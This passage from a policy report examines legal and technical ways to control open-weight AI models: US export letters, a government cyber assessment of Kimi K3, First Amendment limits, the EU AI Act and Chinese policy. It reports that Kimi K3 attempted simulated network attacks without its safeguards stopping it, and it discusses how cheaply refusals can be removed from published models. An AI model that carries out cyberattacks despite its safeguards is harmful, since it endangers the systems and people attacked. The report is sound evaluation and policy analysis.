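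Lawyers doubt whether the department had the power to do this. According to the Harvard Law Review, it used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. But Anthropic's weights had stayed on its servers, and an article in Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, finds it far from clear that a foreigner's remote use of a model is an export. The government might argue that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology, which the article considers arguable.

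Whatever its legal basis, the order worked because Anthropic controlled every working copy of the model. American customers also lost access, although the order did not target them. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter would have stopped only Anthropic's own service.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, government testers at the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

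The testers asked Kimi K3 to attack 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It still did better than any earlier open model they compared it with, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and contained a route deliberately left for the attacker, so the network test shows only that Kimi K3 could break into small, badly protected systems once it had a foothold.

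These results did little to justify an emergency ban. A trade dispute was at least as important a reason for the American proposals that month. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers, The Decoder reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and there were proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to a second article in Lawfare. The industry letter on open weights was a response to this pressure.

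Bessent also warned that "open source is not open season on American IP [intellectual property]". Stout recognises this as a complaint about unfair trade, not safety. A sanction for copying would not apply to a dangerous model trained without copying, and might apply to a harmless one. Mozilla, which signed the industry letter, wrote in the September edition of its report that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

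*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests for every model, whatever country it comes from, and a ban on those that fail. Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by distilling or retraining them. This is his weakest argument, since the developer of a closed model can notice and block such attempts. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge the release on that result.

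The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that a first test can be quick. The institutes published it within a week, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. But the test was preliminary and covered only one kind of risk, and neither institute had the power to make Moonshot delay the release.

### Would a licence to publish survive in court?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would face the First Amendment arguments first made about encryption code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights. They also classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, the kind of pre-publication licensing that the encryption professors fought.

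Under the Third Circuit's approach to printable guns, a court would ask what the weights communicate and to whom. A developer would probably struggle to answer, because weights are far less readable than source code, though researchers do study and exchange them. No court has settled the question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to do so.

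In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. A similar rule for reviewing model weights before release would protect developers from officials who never answer. But the burden of proof would be a problem, because officials could seldom prove that a model would cause a very rare catastrophe.

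### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-source developers from some requirements. If they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model, they do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and business customers. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Developers who qualify for these exemptions must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

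The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American export threshold, and the Commission can add other models. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply equally to open and closed models, so the European law is stricter on advanced open models than anything the United States enforces.

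Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce its risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers over a company with European customers, but a small foreign laboratory that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has less to lose. A recall also cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

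The Act also does little about people who alter a published model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, they generally count as its new provider only if their changes use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that. The threshold spares hobbyists and small firms much paperwork, but it also means that someone who removes the safeguards and shares the result usually has no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model.

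### What China wants from open models

Chinese companies make many of the most capable open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government certainly has the ability to prevent such releases, by law or by other means. So far it has let the companies publish.

In a speech on 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". He also asked for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better precautions against losing control of it. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has yet to decide how to balance them, and disagrees with observers who took the speech as a decision to support open weights whatever the risk.

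China has several reasons to allow open models. They bring Chinese companies attention, investors and skilled staff, put Chinese technology into products around the world, and undercut expensive American services. American limits on chip sales may also encourage companies to publish their models, because a company short of chips struggles to serve its customers while training its next model. Publishing eases that problem by letting other people run the model on their own computers.

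Webster doubts observers' long-standing prediction that Beijing will close its models for fear of dissidents, since Chinese internet users already have to verify their identity and the authorities watch the large platforms closely. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a change of policy. DeepSeek's December policy of tiered releases suggests that at least one company is preparing for stricter conditions.

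### One model published abroad

Suppose a laboratory outside the United States and Europe publishes a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and people on every continent download it within a day. The legal measures still available differ mainly in whom they can reach.

| Measure | Acts on | Effect on existing copies | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence for open weights | Developer | None | The developer has to check who downloads, so release is no longer open |
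| Government review before release | Developer | None | A wait for each new model |
| EU powers under the AI Act | Developer | Very little | Some developers may avoid Europe |
| Sanctions | Developer and its business partners | None | Customers have to leave its paid services |
| Ban on hosting | Download sites and cloud companies | Makes them harder to find and run | Start-ups and researchers lose a cheap model |
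| Ban on possession | User | Persuades some people to delete them | People who downloaded it lawfully risk prosecution |
| Chip controls | Hardware | Limits large-scale use in some countries | Chips become dearer or unavailable there |

The first four could still influence the laboratory's next release, or prevent this one if a government acted in time. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work against copies that already exist, but "only at the right chokepoints". Since the file itself is beyond control, the obvious chokepoints are the services that distribute and run it and the chips it needs.

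**Hosts.** MacCarthy points out that most people get open models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American ban can reach all of these companies. He accepts that a banned model would survive underground, as stolen credit cards do, but expects it to lose its appeal for ordinary users. He compares this to gun control, which works in many countries even though some criminals still have guns. The comparison overstates his case, because a smuggler has to bring in each gun separately, while one leaked copy of a model can supply everyone. A ban would still deter many careless and unskilled attackers, but it would do almost nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service or a gang with servers in a country that ignores the ban.

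Restricting Chinese open models would affect lawful users immediately. Many American start-ups build on them, and Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed one on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price. Losing access might be acceptable for a hacking model that had failed a fair test, but a ban on every Chinese model would also remove models that add no danger. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that if American open models were restricted, foreign governments and universities that cannot afford closed models would build on Chinese ones.

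A ban on possessing a model would resemble laws against possessing images of child abuse, which police can enforce partly by recognising known files. A model is harder to recognise because even slight retraining changes the file, and police would seldom have a reason to look for it. Hacking laws already cover what attackers do with a model, so a possession offence would mainly help when police found the model before an attack and could not prove that the user was planning one.

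**Hardware.** Webster notes that running the largest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, but an attacker can rent a small part of that. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cloud companies could check their customers more carefully, at some loss of privacy, but attackers need these companies less as smaller models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Chip controls therefore do more to slow the training of future models than to keep people from using models already released.

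Since no country can recall the copies, governments can act most effectively before publication, and the developer's own government is usually best placed to do so. For a Chinese laboratory, that is the Chinese government. MacCarthy thinks the United States and China could agree on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, much as they already cooperate against online scam centres. He proposes that every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, should have to pass the same safety tests to enter the American market. He argues that the US government gives up one of the few incentives it could offer by leaving open models out of its own review.
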